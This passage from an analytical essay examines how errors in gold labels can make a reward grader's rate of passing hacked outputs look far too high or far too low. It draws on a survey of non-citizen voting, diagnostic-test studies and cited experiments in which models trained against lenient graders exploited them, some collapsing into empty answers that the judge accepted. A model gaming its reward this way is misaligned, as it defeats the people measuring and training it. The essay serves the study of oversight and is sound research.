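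Richman and colleagues also argue that the people who changed their answer voted too rarely to be citizens, at 7.1% compared with 71.2% of consistent citizens. This comparison is unfair because most of them went from non-citizen to citizen and may have naturalised after the 2010 election. But only 3 of the 20 who went from citizen to non-citizen (15%) had voted. If these 20 were typical citizens with a 70% chance of voting, the chance of so few voters would be less than one in a million. Some of them may really have been non-citizens, as Richman and colleagues believe. Or citizens who tick the wrong box may be less interested in politics than most, or harder to match to voting records. Either way, the prediction of 13 voters was too high.

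Richman and colleagues' main calculation uses a third interview, in 2014. Of 9,430 people who had twice said they were citizens, 4 now said they were not, an error rate of 0.042%. They applied this rate to the 45,221 respondents in the full 2012 survey whom Catalist could match to its records. At that rate, about 15 citizens with a recorded vote should have misreported their citizenship. The survey had 32 apparent non-citizen voters, and they estimated a probability of 0.00017 that misreporting would produce that many.

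Even if this calculation is right, nearly half of the apparent non-citizen voters were citizens. The calculation also treats the error rate as exact, although it is based on only four people. Four cases in 9,430 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 0.11%, and a rate of 0.087% would account for all 32 voters.

*Non-Citizen Voting Revisited*, a blog post hosted by Temple University, describes the data on immigration attitudes as the best evidence for Richman and colleagues. Only 22% of the 32 apparent voters wanted more border patrols, compared with 32% of non-citizens who hadn't voted and 57% of citizens. But 12 of the 20 people whose answer changed from citizen to non-citizen had earlier described themselves as immigrants who had become citizens, so naturalised citizens are a better comparison. Their views were usually closer to those of the apparent voters. For example, 26%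 of naturalised citizens wanted the police to be able to question anyone they suspected of being in the country illegally, compared with 25% of the apparent voters. But 45% of naturalised citizens wanted more border patrols, still far above the apparent voters' 22%.

The voting records can be wrong too. One of the 85 consistent non-citizens had a recorded vote in 2012, but she said in both interviews that she was not registered. Ansolabehere and colleagues suspect that Catalist matched her to someone else's record. Richman and colleagues point to 102 people in the 2012 survey whom Catalist could match and who said they did not vote because they were not citizens. Two of them had recorded votes, which could be real votes that they hid or bad matches.

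The evidence on registration is somewhat stronger. Of the same 102 people, 11 had active voter registrations, and one survey respondent wrote that they had received a registration card by mistake and did not intend to use it. Some non-citizens probably end up on the voter rolls, though this does not show that they vote.

The dispute later reached a federal court in Kansas, where Richman and Ansolabehere testified for opposing sides. The court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2018) states that misreported citizenship could account for all of Richman's published findings on non-citizen voting. That limits what the data can support, but does not establish that no non-citizen voted. In *Dear Signers of the Open Letter*, a response to political scientists who had criticised the 2014 study, Richman defends most of the analysis but concedes that its highest estimate, 2.8 million votes,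 is almost certainly far too high.

The reply rebuts the claim that the rate is zero, but it does not justify the estimate of 6.4%. The survey cannot distinguish a small rate of non-citizen voting from none.

### Why the survey was more fragile

In both cases, a large group supplied many of the apparent members of a small one:

| | Rewarded programs | Survey respondents interviewed twice |
|---|---|---|
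| Large group | About 17,470 sound programs | 18,878 citizens |
| Label false-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Labelled as the rare kind | 2,821 | 105 |
| Probably mislabelled | 1,479 (52%) | 20 (19%) |

The survey's labels were much more accurate than Zhang's, and a smaller share of its rare group was mislabelled. But about half of Zhang's apparent cases were real, while misreporting could explain every apparent non-citizen voter in the survey.

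The difference lies in what each study measured. Zhang counted wrong programs, and 52% of those counted were mislabelled, so correcting the labels cut the count roughly in half. Richman and colleagues measured how often members of a rare group did something that most of the large group does. If few or no non-citizens vote, even a small number of citizens mislabelled as non-citizens can account for all of the apparent non-citizen votes. Mislabelling can inflate a grader's false-positive rate in the same way, because that rate measures how often hacks pass, and nearly all sound outputs pass.

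The two kinds of label error also call for different checks. A citizen who ticks the wrong box by accident will probably tick the right one next time, so asking twice exposes most slips. Running a defective test again gives the same wrong answer, so Zhang had to compare the tests with the exercises' instructions to find the mistakes. Zhang could make this comparison for every program, but the survey researchers could not look up anyone's citizenship and had to infer it from other answers.

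The 20 people whose answers changed from citizen to non-citizen also reveal a weakness in the arithmetic so far. The running example assumes that mislabelled sound outputs pass the grader as often as other sound outputs, just as Ansolabehere and colleagues assumed that misreporting citizens vote as often as other citizens. But if all 20 really were citizens, they voted at about a fifth of the usual rate.

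## What changes when label errors follow the grader's verdict?

If citizens who misreport their status vote that rarely, they would add about 3 voters to the apparent non-citizens instead of the predicted 13. The distortion therefore depends on both how many members of the large group are mislabeled and which ones.

Likewise, if the outputs an auditor mislabels as hacks are mostly ones the grader failed, the "hacked" group gains outputs that did not pass, and the grader's measured false-positive rate falls.

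Label errors are *differential*, a term also used in epidemiology, when their rate among items with the same true label depends on the grader's verdict. *Information bias*, a chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), gives the example of interviews about pesticides. People with cancer may have searched their memories for a cause, so they may report minor exposures that healthy people forget. Errors in reported exposure then depend on whether the person is ill.

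### Four label error rates instead of two

To allow for differential error, split each label error rate by the reward the output received. Let *a*₁ be the share of passed sound outputs that the auditor labels hacked, and *a*₀ the share of failed sound outputs. Let *b*₁ be the share of passed hacks that the auditor labels sound, and *b*₀ the share of failed hacks. The earlier rates are averages of these:

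*a* = *ta*₁ + (1 − *t*)*a*₀ and *b* = *fb*₁ + (1 − *f*)*b*₀

Two kinds of output count as measured false positives. Passed hacks that the auditor catches make up a share *pf*(1 − *b*₁) of the audit set, and passed sound outputs that the auditor mislabels make up a share (1 − *p*)*ta*₁. Dividing their sum by the size of the "hacked" group gives the general formula:

*m* = [*pf*(1 − *b*₁) + (1 − *p*)*ta*₁] / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

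The denominator is the same as before, so the mislabelled share *w* is too. Only the pass rates inside the group change. Among the hacks that the auditor catches, the pass rate is *f*′ = *f*(1 − *b*₁)/(1 − *b*). Among the sound outputs that the auditor mislabels, it is *t*′ = *ta*₁/*a*. The measured rate is still a weighted average:

*m* = (1 − *w*)*f*′ + *wt*′

If the auditor's errors ignore the verdict, then *a*₁ = *a*₀ and *b*₁ = *b*₀, so *t*′ = *t* and *f*′ = *f*, and the formula becomes the earlier one. Otherwise, the bias has two parts:

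*m* − *f* = *w*(*t*′ − *f*) − (1 − *w*)(*f* − *f*′)

The measured rate can therefore be too low in two ways. False alarms can be so concentrated among failed outputs that *t*′ drops below *f*, or misses can occur among the hacks that passed, which lowers *f*′.

### From 68.4% to 1.7%

This version of the running example keeps the same totals. The auditor again mislabels 198 sound outputs and misses 10 hacks, but now the grader had failed all 198 of those sound outputs and passed 5 of the 10 missed hacks.

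| Truth | Gold label | Outputs | Passed, if errors ignore the verdict | Passed, if errors follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | Hacked | 90 | 9 | 5 |
| Sound | Hacked | 198 | 188.1 | 0 |
| Hacked | Sound | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Sound | Sound | 9,702 | 9,216.9 | 9,405 |

The "hacked" group has 288 outputs in both cases. With independent errors, 197 of them had passed, for a measured rate of 68.4%. When errors follow the verdict, only 5 had passed, for a measured rate of 1.7%. The true rate is 10% in both cases.

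In this second case, the auditor rejects 198 of the 495 failed sound outputs and none of the passed ones, so *a*₀ is 40% and *a*₁ is zero. The auditor misses half of the passed hacks but only 5 of the 90 failed ones, so *b*₁ is 50% and *b*₀ is 5.6%. The averages are still 2% and 10%, and the labels are still 97.9% accurate. With only those averages fixed, the measured rate can be anywhere from zero, if every error agrees with the grader's verdict, to 72.2%, if every error contradicts it.

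The audit also overstates the grader's other results. The grader appears to pass 96.9% of sound outputs when the true rate is 95%, and its measured Youden's index is 0.95 when the true value is 0.85. With independent label errors, the measured index was about 0.26.

Most of the reversal comes from the sound outputs. Moving the false alarms to failed outputs accounts for 65.3 points of the 66.7-point fall in the measured rate, and moving the missed hacks accounts for the other 1.4. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, explain why. They split the bias in a test's measured sensitivity into one term for the reference test's own errors and another for errors that the two tests share. The second term weights the shared errors in each class by how common the class is. In their example with 10% prevalence, varying the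 shared errors among healthy people changed the measured sensitivity more than varying those among sick people did.

In the break-even example described earlier, a classifier that catches 80% of positives appeared to catch only 90 of 180. Foody gives a second version in which the classifier makes every error that the reference makes. The classifier then agrees with the reference on all 90 negatives that the reference wrongly calls positive, and appears to catch 170 of 180. In grader terms, a true false-positive rate of 20% is measured as 50% when the label errors are independent of the grader's errors, and as 5.6% when the grader shares all of them.

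Label errors that follow the grader's verdict can make even a worthless grader look excellent. Foody simulated a classifier that was no better than a coin toss and judged it by labels that were wrong 30% of the time, always on items the classifier also got wrong. The classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection, appeared to be as high as 0.65. If the same error rates applied to 10,000 outputs, 100 of them hacked, the auditor would label 3,040 outputs as hacked, and the grader would have passed only 20 of those. Its measured false-positive rate would be 0.7%, although it actually passes half of all hacks.

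### How lopsided must the false alarms be?

These examples assume total overlap, at least for the false alarms. To find out how much is really needed, suppose that misses ignore the verdict, so *f*′ = *f*. The measured rate is then too low only if *t*′ is below *f*, which happens when

*a*₀ / *a*₁ > [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *f*) / *f*]

For the running example's grader, the right-hand side is 19 × 9 = 171, so the auditor must be more than 171 times as likely to mislabel a sound output that the grader failed as to mislabel one that it passed. The prevalence of hacks and the overall false-alarm rate don't affect this threshold, but they do affect the size of the bias above and below it.

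The next table keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 2% and varies only how the false alarms divide between failed and passed outputs.

| How many times likelier the auditor is to mislabel a failed sound output | Pass rate of the mislabelled sound outputs (*t*′) | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 68.4% |
| 10 | 65.5% | 48.2% |
| 50 | 27.5% | 22.1% |
| 171 | 10% | 10% |
| Every false alarm is on a failed output | 0% | 3.1% |

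Even a tenfold difference leaves the measured rate almost five times too high. At the threshold, the auditor rejects 36% of the sound outputs that failed and only 0.2% of those that passed. An auditor working separately from the grader would probably not show such a large gap, but one who takes labels from the same faulty reference solution as the grader easily could.

The threshold is high because this grader is good. The right-hand side of the condition is the grader's odds ratio, which is the odds that a sound output passes (19 to 1) divided by the odds that a hack passes (1 to 9). For a poor grader that passes 80% of sound outputs and 60% of hacks, the threshold is only about 2.7.

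Differential error therefore most easily understates the false-positive rate when the grader is bad. Suppose the auditor is ten times as likely to mislabel a sound output that the grader failed as one it passed, and still mislabels 2% of sound outputs overall. The poor grader's measured rate would be 38.4%, well below its true 60%. The good grader's would be 48.2%, far above its true 10%, so it would look like the worse grader.

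The common assumption that nondifferential error can only make an association look weaker may not hold when the error is only approximately nondifferential. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) presents examples of this from epidemiology. For the grader, the association is between soundness and passing. A small departure from nondifferential error is enough to exaggerate the grader's ability to catch hacks when this association is weak, but it takes a large departure when the association is strong.

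### Misses that fall on the hacks that passed

If the auditor never labels a sound output as hacked, *w* is zero and the measured rate is *f*′. This rate is too low whenever *b*₁ is even slightly greater than *b*₀. A hack that fools the grader may well fool the auditor too, so this condition is much easier to meet than a 171-fold imbalance.

A small difference between the auditor's miss rates for passed and rejected hacks still produces only a small bias. If the grader passes 10 of 100 hacks, and the auditor misses 10 hacks overall but is twice as likely to miss one that passed, the measured false-positive rate is 9.1% instead of 10%. If half of the 10 missed hacks had passed, the measured rate is 5 / 90, or 5.6%. The measured rate is zero if the auditor misses exactly the 10 hacks that the grader passed.

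The bias grows quickly when the auditor misses more hacks. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs an example where the reference test never gives a false alarm but finds only half the cases. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80%, but it appears to be 96% when the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among sick patients.

For a grader, this is equivalent to a true false-positive rate of 20% being measured as 4%. Out of 1,000 hacks, the grader passes 200 and the auditor catches 500, but only 20 of those 500 had passed. The auditor misses 90% of the passed hacks and 40% of the failed ones, a ratio of only 2.25. An earlier section suggested that a stricter standard of proof could help by reducing false alarms in exchange for more misses. This example shows why that trade is risky if the remaining misses are mostly hacks that the grader also missed.

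A few false alarms can cancel the underestimate that concentrated misses cause. Suppose 5 of the 10 missed hacks had passed, and the auditor also mislabels some sound outputs as hacks, regardless of the grader's verdict. With 4 false alarms among the 9,900 sound outputs, the measured rate is still slightly too low, at about 9.4%. With 5, it is slightly too high. With the running example's 198 false alarms, the measured rate would be 65.3% even if the auditor missed every passed hack. Concentrated misses therefore cause an underestimate only when false alarms are much rarer than hacks.

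### The same overlap can push either way

Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) showed in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* that errors shared by a test and its reference can make the test look either better or worse than it is. Some researchers had argued that shared errors always make the test look better, because they raise its agreement with the reference. The direction depends on the prevalence of the disease, the test's true accuracy, and how strongly the errors are correlated among sick people and among healthy people.

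In one of their examples, the test and the reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and their errors have a moderate positive dependence. The test's measured sensitivity is too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common. The opposite holds for specificity.

A grader's measured false-positive rate is therefore too high when hacks are rare and too low when they are common. Here, "moderate" means a correlation of 0.5 within each class. The grader's true false-positive rate is 20% in every row of this table.

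| Prevalence of hacks | Measured rate, independent errors | Measured rate, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.7% | 38.8% |
| 10% | 61.5% | 30.8% |
| 33.3% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| 90% | 21.6% | 10.8% |

With this correlation, the hacks that the auditor catches pass 10% of the time, the sound outputs that the auditor mislabels as hacks pass 40% of the time, and the true rate lies in between. The measured rate is an average over both kinds of output, so it moves towards 40% when hacks are rare and most of the outputs labelled as hacks are sound, and towards 10% when hacks are common. It can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how common hacks are. In Foody's example, both kinds of output pass less often than hacks in general, so the measured rate is too low however common hacks are.

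The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003) gives an example in which the bias changes direction. A new test misses 7 of 51 sick patients, or 13.7%. The imperfect standard used to judge it misses 11 of the 51, including 6 of those same 7. Among 220 patients, the new test appears to miss only 4 of the 44 whom the standard calls sick, or 9.1%, which is an underestimate. The draft then quadruples the number of healthy patients while keeping both tests' error rates the same. The new test now appears to miss 13 of 56, or 23.2%, which is an overestimate.

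The switch matters for audits that count all incorrect outputs instead of only hacks. With independent errors, the running example's labels worked well when 40% of outputs should have failed, giving a measured rate of 12.7%. If the auditor were instead ten times as likely to mislabel a sound output that failed as one that passed, and half of the missed bad outputs had passed, the measured rate would be 7.5%. At 1% prevalence, the same tendencies would give 46.8%. As prevalence rises, the measured rate goes from too high to too low at about 22%, so a developer who used both kinds of audit could underestimate how often the grader passes incorrect outputs and greatly overestimate how often it passes hacks.

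### A reversal in real labels

Label errors that follow another variable have reversed a finding in real data. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. By the raters' majority vote, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of depth in a reply thread. When the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 labels the same comments, toxicity rises by 0.93 points per level.

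Haiku's false alarms increase with depth because deeper replies address someone as "you" more often. Haiku flags 12% of non-toxic comments with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a 5% sample, changing nothing else, and this removed two thirds of the false rise.

Reply depth here corresponds to the grader's verdict in an audit. Yue and Vance prove that label errors whose rates are the same at every depth can only shrink a trend across depth, by a factor equal to the labeller's Youden's index. Errors can create or reverse a trend only if their rates vary with depth, and overall agreement reveals little about whether they do. A labeller with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9, which most researchers would call excellent, could report any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.

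The usual correction for label error made the result worse. It assumes nondifferential errors and divides by the index, which raised Haiku's false trend from 0.93 to 2.02. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated dependent errors and also found that corrections assuming independence performed poorly. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* compares some of the models that allow for such dependence.

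### What an underestimate costs

Suppose a developer approves any grader with a measured false-positive rate below 5%. The grader in the running example actually passes 10% of hacks. The developer would reject it with independent label errors, where its measured rate is 68.4%, but approve it with the differential errors in the reversed example, where its measured rate is 1.7%. The developer could even approve a grader that passes 24% of hacks. Its measured rate would be 4.9% if every false alarm fell on an output the grader failed and the grader passed all 10 missed hacks.

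An overestimate is also easier to discover than an underestimate. A developer who rereads the 197 apparent false positives in the original example will find that 188 of them are sound. In the reversed example, there are only 5 to reread, and all 5 are real hacks, so the labels seem correct. The errors are in outputs that this check doesn't cover. Of the 283 outputs that failed and were labeled "hacked", 198 are sound, and of the 9,410 that passed and were labeled "sound", 5 are hacks.

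Later audits might not reveal the problem either. If training made hacks ten times as common while the four label error rates stayed the same, rewarded hacks would rise from 10 to 100 per 10,000 outputs, but the measured rate would rise only from 1.7% to 4.6%, still under the limit.

The harm depends on whether the model learns to exploit the leak. Moya and colleagues trained a model from different starting points. When hacks made up half of the accepted answers at the start, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout training. When they made up a tenth, both rose. By that measure, the running example starts with a mild problem, since hacks make up only about 0.1% of the grader's passes, but the model could still come to rely on a single exploit that always works.

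Several experiments show that training against a lenient grader can harm a model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately flawed graders while an exact grader scored every output in the background. One grader that accepted too much lowered the model's true reward, compared with exact-reward training, in every repeated run, although the loss was not statistically significant in all of them. A second lenient grader with a different flaw did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

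*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. On responses from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one agreed 92% of the time. On medical questions, the weak grader's rate of incorrect credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, for models of three sizes. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200, while the one trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

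## Which ways of labelling make errors follow the verdict?

Label errors that agree with the grader's verdict lower the measured false-positive rate, and errors that conflict with it raise the rate. Common labelling procedures differ in which of these errors they produce.

### Labelling with the verdict in view

An auditor may see the verdict because the log ends with the test results, or because the labelling tool shows the grader's decision as a suggestion to confirm or change. Suppose the auditor first forms an opinion, with the same error rates as in the running example, but sometimes adopts the grader's verdict when the two conflict. The true false-positive rate is 10% throughout.

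| How often the auditor gives way | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 68.4% |
| 10% of conflicts | 55.8% |
| 25% | 40.8% |
| 50% | 22.6% |
| 75% | 9.6% |
| 90% | 3.5% |

At 75%, the labels are worse than before. They are wrong for about 421 sound outputs instead of 198, and miss about 8 of the 10 hacks that passed. The measured rate is almost right because these two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out.

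Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, treat this as a form of incorporation bias, in which a test's result helps decide who counts as sick. This makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. In one example, two cardiologists decided which emergency patients had heart failure. They saw the chest X-rays but not the results of the blood test under study. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues point out that this shows only that the cardiologists relied heavily on the X-rays. We can't tell how large the bias was, because nobody knows what the cardiologists would have decided without the X-rays.

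The verdict can also determine which outputs get labelled. A developer who worries most about rewarded hacks might label every passed output but only a tenth of the failed ones. Even with perfect labels, the "hacked" group would contain 10 passed hacks and 9 failed ones, so the measured false-positive rate would be 53%. Counting each labelled failure ten times would correct this.

### Gold labels from a related model

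If the grader and the labeller are both language models, they may make the same mistakes even if neither sees the other's answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair.

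The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always err together. For *n* judges with an average correlation *r*, the number of effective votes is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the pairs.

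A third of Kohli's sentence pairs came from those people disagreed about most, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel also had only about two effective votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors can overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Choosing a labeller from another company may not help much, since the average correlation among the paper's six frontier models was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within one company. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across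 families.

The next table applies some of these correlations to the running example. It assumes that the grader's and labeller's errors are equally correlated among hacks and among sound outputs, and that their error rates stay the same.

| Error correlation | Source of the figure | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 68.4% |
| 0.07 | Frontier models paired with small open models | 60.9% |
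| 0.39 | Kohli's nine judges | 26.2% |
| 0.56 | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 8.0% |

At a correlation of 0.56, the shared errors more than cancel the inflation, so the measured rate falls below the true one. That result is fragile, because the correlation comes from a task with different error rates. Hossain and colleagues also report that all three models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Applying that ratio to the audit instead of the correlation would give a measured rate of 43.1%. A developer who knows only that two models make similar mistakes therefore can't tell whether the audit's result is too high or too low.

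The small open models shared few errors with the frontier models, but they were right only 66% of the time, so using a weaker labeller isn't an easy solution either.

### Test suites with the same blind spot

For programming tasks, the grader's verdict and the gold label may both come from test suites. If both suites take their expected answers from the same faulty reference solution, a correct program fails both. If neither suite tests some behaviour, a hack that exploits the gap passes both. Either way, the label agrees with the verdict and the measured rate falls. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, are wrong, so suites built from the same references could easily share defects.

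The overlap is worst when the gold suite contains all of the grader's tests, because every output that fails the grader then also fails the gold suite. In the running example, this includes all 495 sound outputs that the grader failed. Even if the extra tests were flawless, the "hacked" group would contain 595 outputs, of which only 10 had passed the grader, so the measured false-positive rate would be 1.7%.

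Writing new tests can cause the opposite error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model wrote tests to close gaps in existing suites, but 61.9% of the time the tests were defective and rejected the official fix. The original suites accept that fix, so an auditor who used the new tests as gold labels would count correct outputs that had passed as false positives, which raises the measured rate.

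### Re-checking the accusations

A developer who measures a false-positive rate of 68.4% would probably recheck the 197 or so apparent false positives. If the reviewer judges every one correctly, the 188 sound outputs among them leave the "hacked" group. That leaves 9 passed hacks, 81 failed hacks and about 10 failed sound outputs in the group, so the measured rate is 9 / 99.9, or 9.0%.

This is a large improvement for 197 reviews, but the procedure only corrects errors that make the grader look bad. The 10 sound outputs that the grader failed stay in the group because nobody re-checks them. They matter more when hacks are rarer or the grader is harsher. If only one output in a thousand were hacked, the same perfect review would give a measured rate of 4.7%. For the harsh grader described earlier, which passes 20% of hacks and 70% of sound outputs, the measured rate would be 12.0% at the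 original prevalence.

The reviewer's own mistakes also affect the measured rate. More than 95% of the re-checked outputs are sound, so a reviewer may get used to clearing them and dismiss a real hack, much as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings. If the reviewer clears all 188 sound outputs and half of the 9 real hacks, the measured rate falls to 4.5 / 95.4, or 4.7%. If the reviewer instead upholds all 9 hacks and a tenth of the false accusations, the rate is 23.4%.

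A better procedure is to re-check every output labelled hacked, whether it passed or not. This takes only 91 more reviews. A perfect reviewer would confirm 90 hacks, 9 of which had passed, and measure a false-positive rate of 10%. This matches the true rate only because the auditor's original misses were unrelated to the verdict. In the reversed example, where half of the missed hacks had passed, the same review would give 5.6%.

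Statisticians call this kind of combined label a *composite reference standard*. It follows a fixed rule that does not depend on the verdict of the test under study. Subtil and colleagues compare an "and" rule, which counts a case as positive only if both reference tests do, with an "or" rule, which needs only one. If the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, the "and" rule gives a measured rate of 14.0% and the "or" rule gives 77.9%. The "or" figure is higher because a false alarm from either reviewer makes the label positive.

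### Re-checking every disagreement

Another approach is to re-check every output where the label and the verdict disagree. In medicine, this is called *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. In the running example, the reviewer would examine the 197 passed outputs labelled hacked and the 494 failed outputs labelled sound.

Even if all 691 reviews are correct, the measured rate is 8.3%, slightly worse than the 9.0% from re-checking only the accusations. The extra reviews add the 9 failed hacks that the auditor missed, but not the one missed hack that passed, so the group has 9 passed hacks, 90 failed hacks and the same 10 failed sound outputs. The measured rate is then 9 / 108.9, or 8.3%.

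Researchers had used this method to evaluate infection tests since at least 1984. They usually compared a new test with culture, which means growing the bacteria in a laboratory, but culture missed some infections that newer tests could detect. Many of a new test's apparent false alarms were therefore real infections, and researchers used a third test to settle the disagreements.

Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that discrepant analysis makes the new test look too accurate even if the third test is perfect. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, credit Miller, Hadgu, and Lipman and Astles with demonstrating the bias algebraically. They also object to the method's logic, because the new test's results help define the standard used to judge it.

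Their example uses a 1991 study of chlamydia in 324 patients at clinics in China and Taiwan. Culture found 23 infections, and the new test missed 3 of them, or 13.0%. A DNA test then settled the 10 disagreements. It confirmed 4 of the 7 infections that only the new test had found and rejected 1 of the 3 that only culture had found. The new test now seemed to miss 2 of 26, or 7.7%.

But the DNA test also found infections in 2 of the 294 patients who had tested negative on both other tests. Alonzo and Pepe counted anyone with a positive culture or DNA test as infected, so the new test missed 5 of 29 infections, or 17.2%. If the DNA test had found 9 infections among the 294, the new test would have missed a third of all infections. The DNA test can be wrong too, so 17.2% may not be the true figure, but the measured miss rate can depend heavily on a few cases that discrepant analysis never checks.

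The bias also depends on prevalence, as Lipman and Astles (1998) found for laboratory specimens in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*. With the running example's grader and perfect reviews, discrepant analysis gives 9.0% when one in ten outputs is hacked, but 4.5% when one in a thousand is.

Green and colleagues partly defended the method in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998). They concluded that its bias in specificity is small and generally less than the bias from using culture alone. However, they found that estimates of sensitivity depend critically on whether culture never gives a false positive or only almost never does. A grader's false-positive rate corresponds to sensitivity, so their conclusion about specificity doesn't apply to it.

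Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, note that either the original estimate or the resolved one may be closer to the truth. In the running example, the resolved estimate of 8.3% is far closer than the original 68.4%. In the FDA's example of 220 patients, the new test misses 13.7% of sick patients but appears to miss 9.1%. Perfectly resolving the disagreements lowers the apparent rate further, to 2.2% (1 in 46), because the 6 sick patients whom both tests missed are still counted as healthy. In the reversed version of the running example, discrepant analysis leaves the measured rate at 1.7%.

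The FDA's final guidance, issued in 2007, rejects the method even when the third test is perfect. It notes that settling disagreements by tossing a coin would also increase a test's apparent agreement with the reference. In the running example, coin tosses would lower the measured false-positive rate from 68.4% to 22.6%, so a large fall after a review is not evidence that the reviewer was right.

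### Checking the cases where both agree

Hawkins and colleagues show how to repair the method with a perfect third test. The researcher also runs the third test on a random sample of the cases where the first two tests agree, then scales the results up to the size of each group. This works even if the first two tests' errors are not independent.

In an invented example of 3,000 specimens, a new test appears to catch 90% of infections. Checking 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results raises the estimate to 95.6%. Re-checking only the disagreements would have given 98.6%. The first method takes 800 checks, while a simple random sample would need about 1,450 for the same precision.

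The saving depends on infections being common, as they are in that example. In the running example, 9,218 outputs passed and were labelled "sound", and only one of them is a hack. Suppose the auditor samples 200 of these and checks everything else correctly. The sample has a 98% chance of missing the hack, in which case the estimate is 9.1%. If the sample includes it, scaling up turns one hack into 46, and the estimate rises to 38%. The method is valid, but a sample of 200 is far too small for such a rare error.

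If the auditor checks only disagreements, the FDA recommends publishing the results separately from the original table. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports its investigation of disagreements separately and does not recalculate the test's accuracy. Other papers still report the revised figures. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* gives a sensitivity of 100% for chlamydia in urine samples after DNA sequencing had settled the disagreements.

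### The limits of blind labelling

Hiding the verdict stops the auditor from deferring to it and makes nondifferential error more plausible, but ordinary false alarms remain. A blind auditor with the running example's error rates and independent errors still measures a false-positive rate of 68.4%. Someone who saw only the two results might prefer the unblinded auditor who deferred to the verdict in 75% of conflicts and reported 9.6%, although that auditor's labels were worse.

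Blinding also cannot stop a deceptive output from fooling both the grader and the auditor. Suppose 10 of the 100 hacks are subtle and 90 are blatant. The grader passes 55% of the subtle hacks and 5% of the blatant ones, or 10 in all. A blind auditor misses hacks at the same rates, and within each kind the auditor's errors are independent of the grader's. But about 3.3 hacks fool both, compared with 1 if the errors were independent overall. If this auditor raised no false alarms, the measured rate would be 7.5% instead of the true 10%. With the usual 198 false alarms, which blinding would not prevent either, it would be 67.7%.

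Blind labellers can still make the same mistakes, because they may share training data or habits of interpretation. The models in Kohli's panel did not see one another's votes, but they shared errors well beyond the items that people found difficult. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The blind annotator in the audit by Jiang and colleagues had help from a language model, which could have reintroduced some of the first judge's mistakes.

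To catch hacks that fool the grader, an auditor needs evidence that the grader doesn't use. METR's staff, for example, could read o3's graphics program, while the scoring code checked only its answer and running time.

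## Can more labels, subtraction or a hack-rich audit set rescue the estimate?

An auditor with no better evidence can collect more labels, subtract the expected label errors, or audit a set in which hacks are common. In the running example, where label errors are unrelated to the grader's verdict, more labels do not help on their own. Subtraction works only if the auditor knows the label false-alarm rate almost exactly. A hack-rich set works much better, but only if its hacks are representative of the ones the estimate is meant to cover.

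### More labels of the same quality

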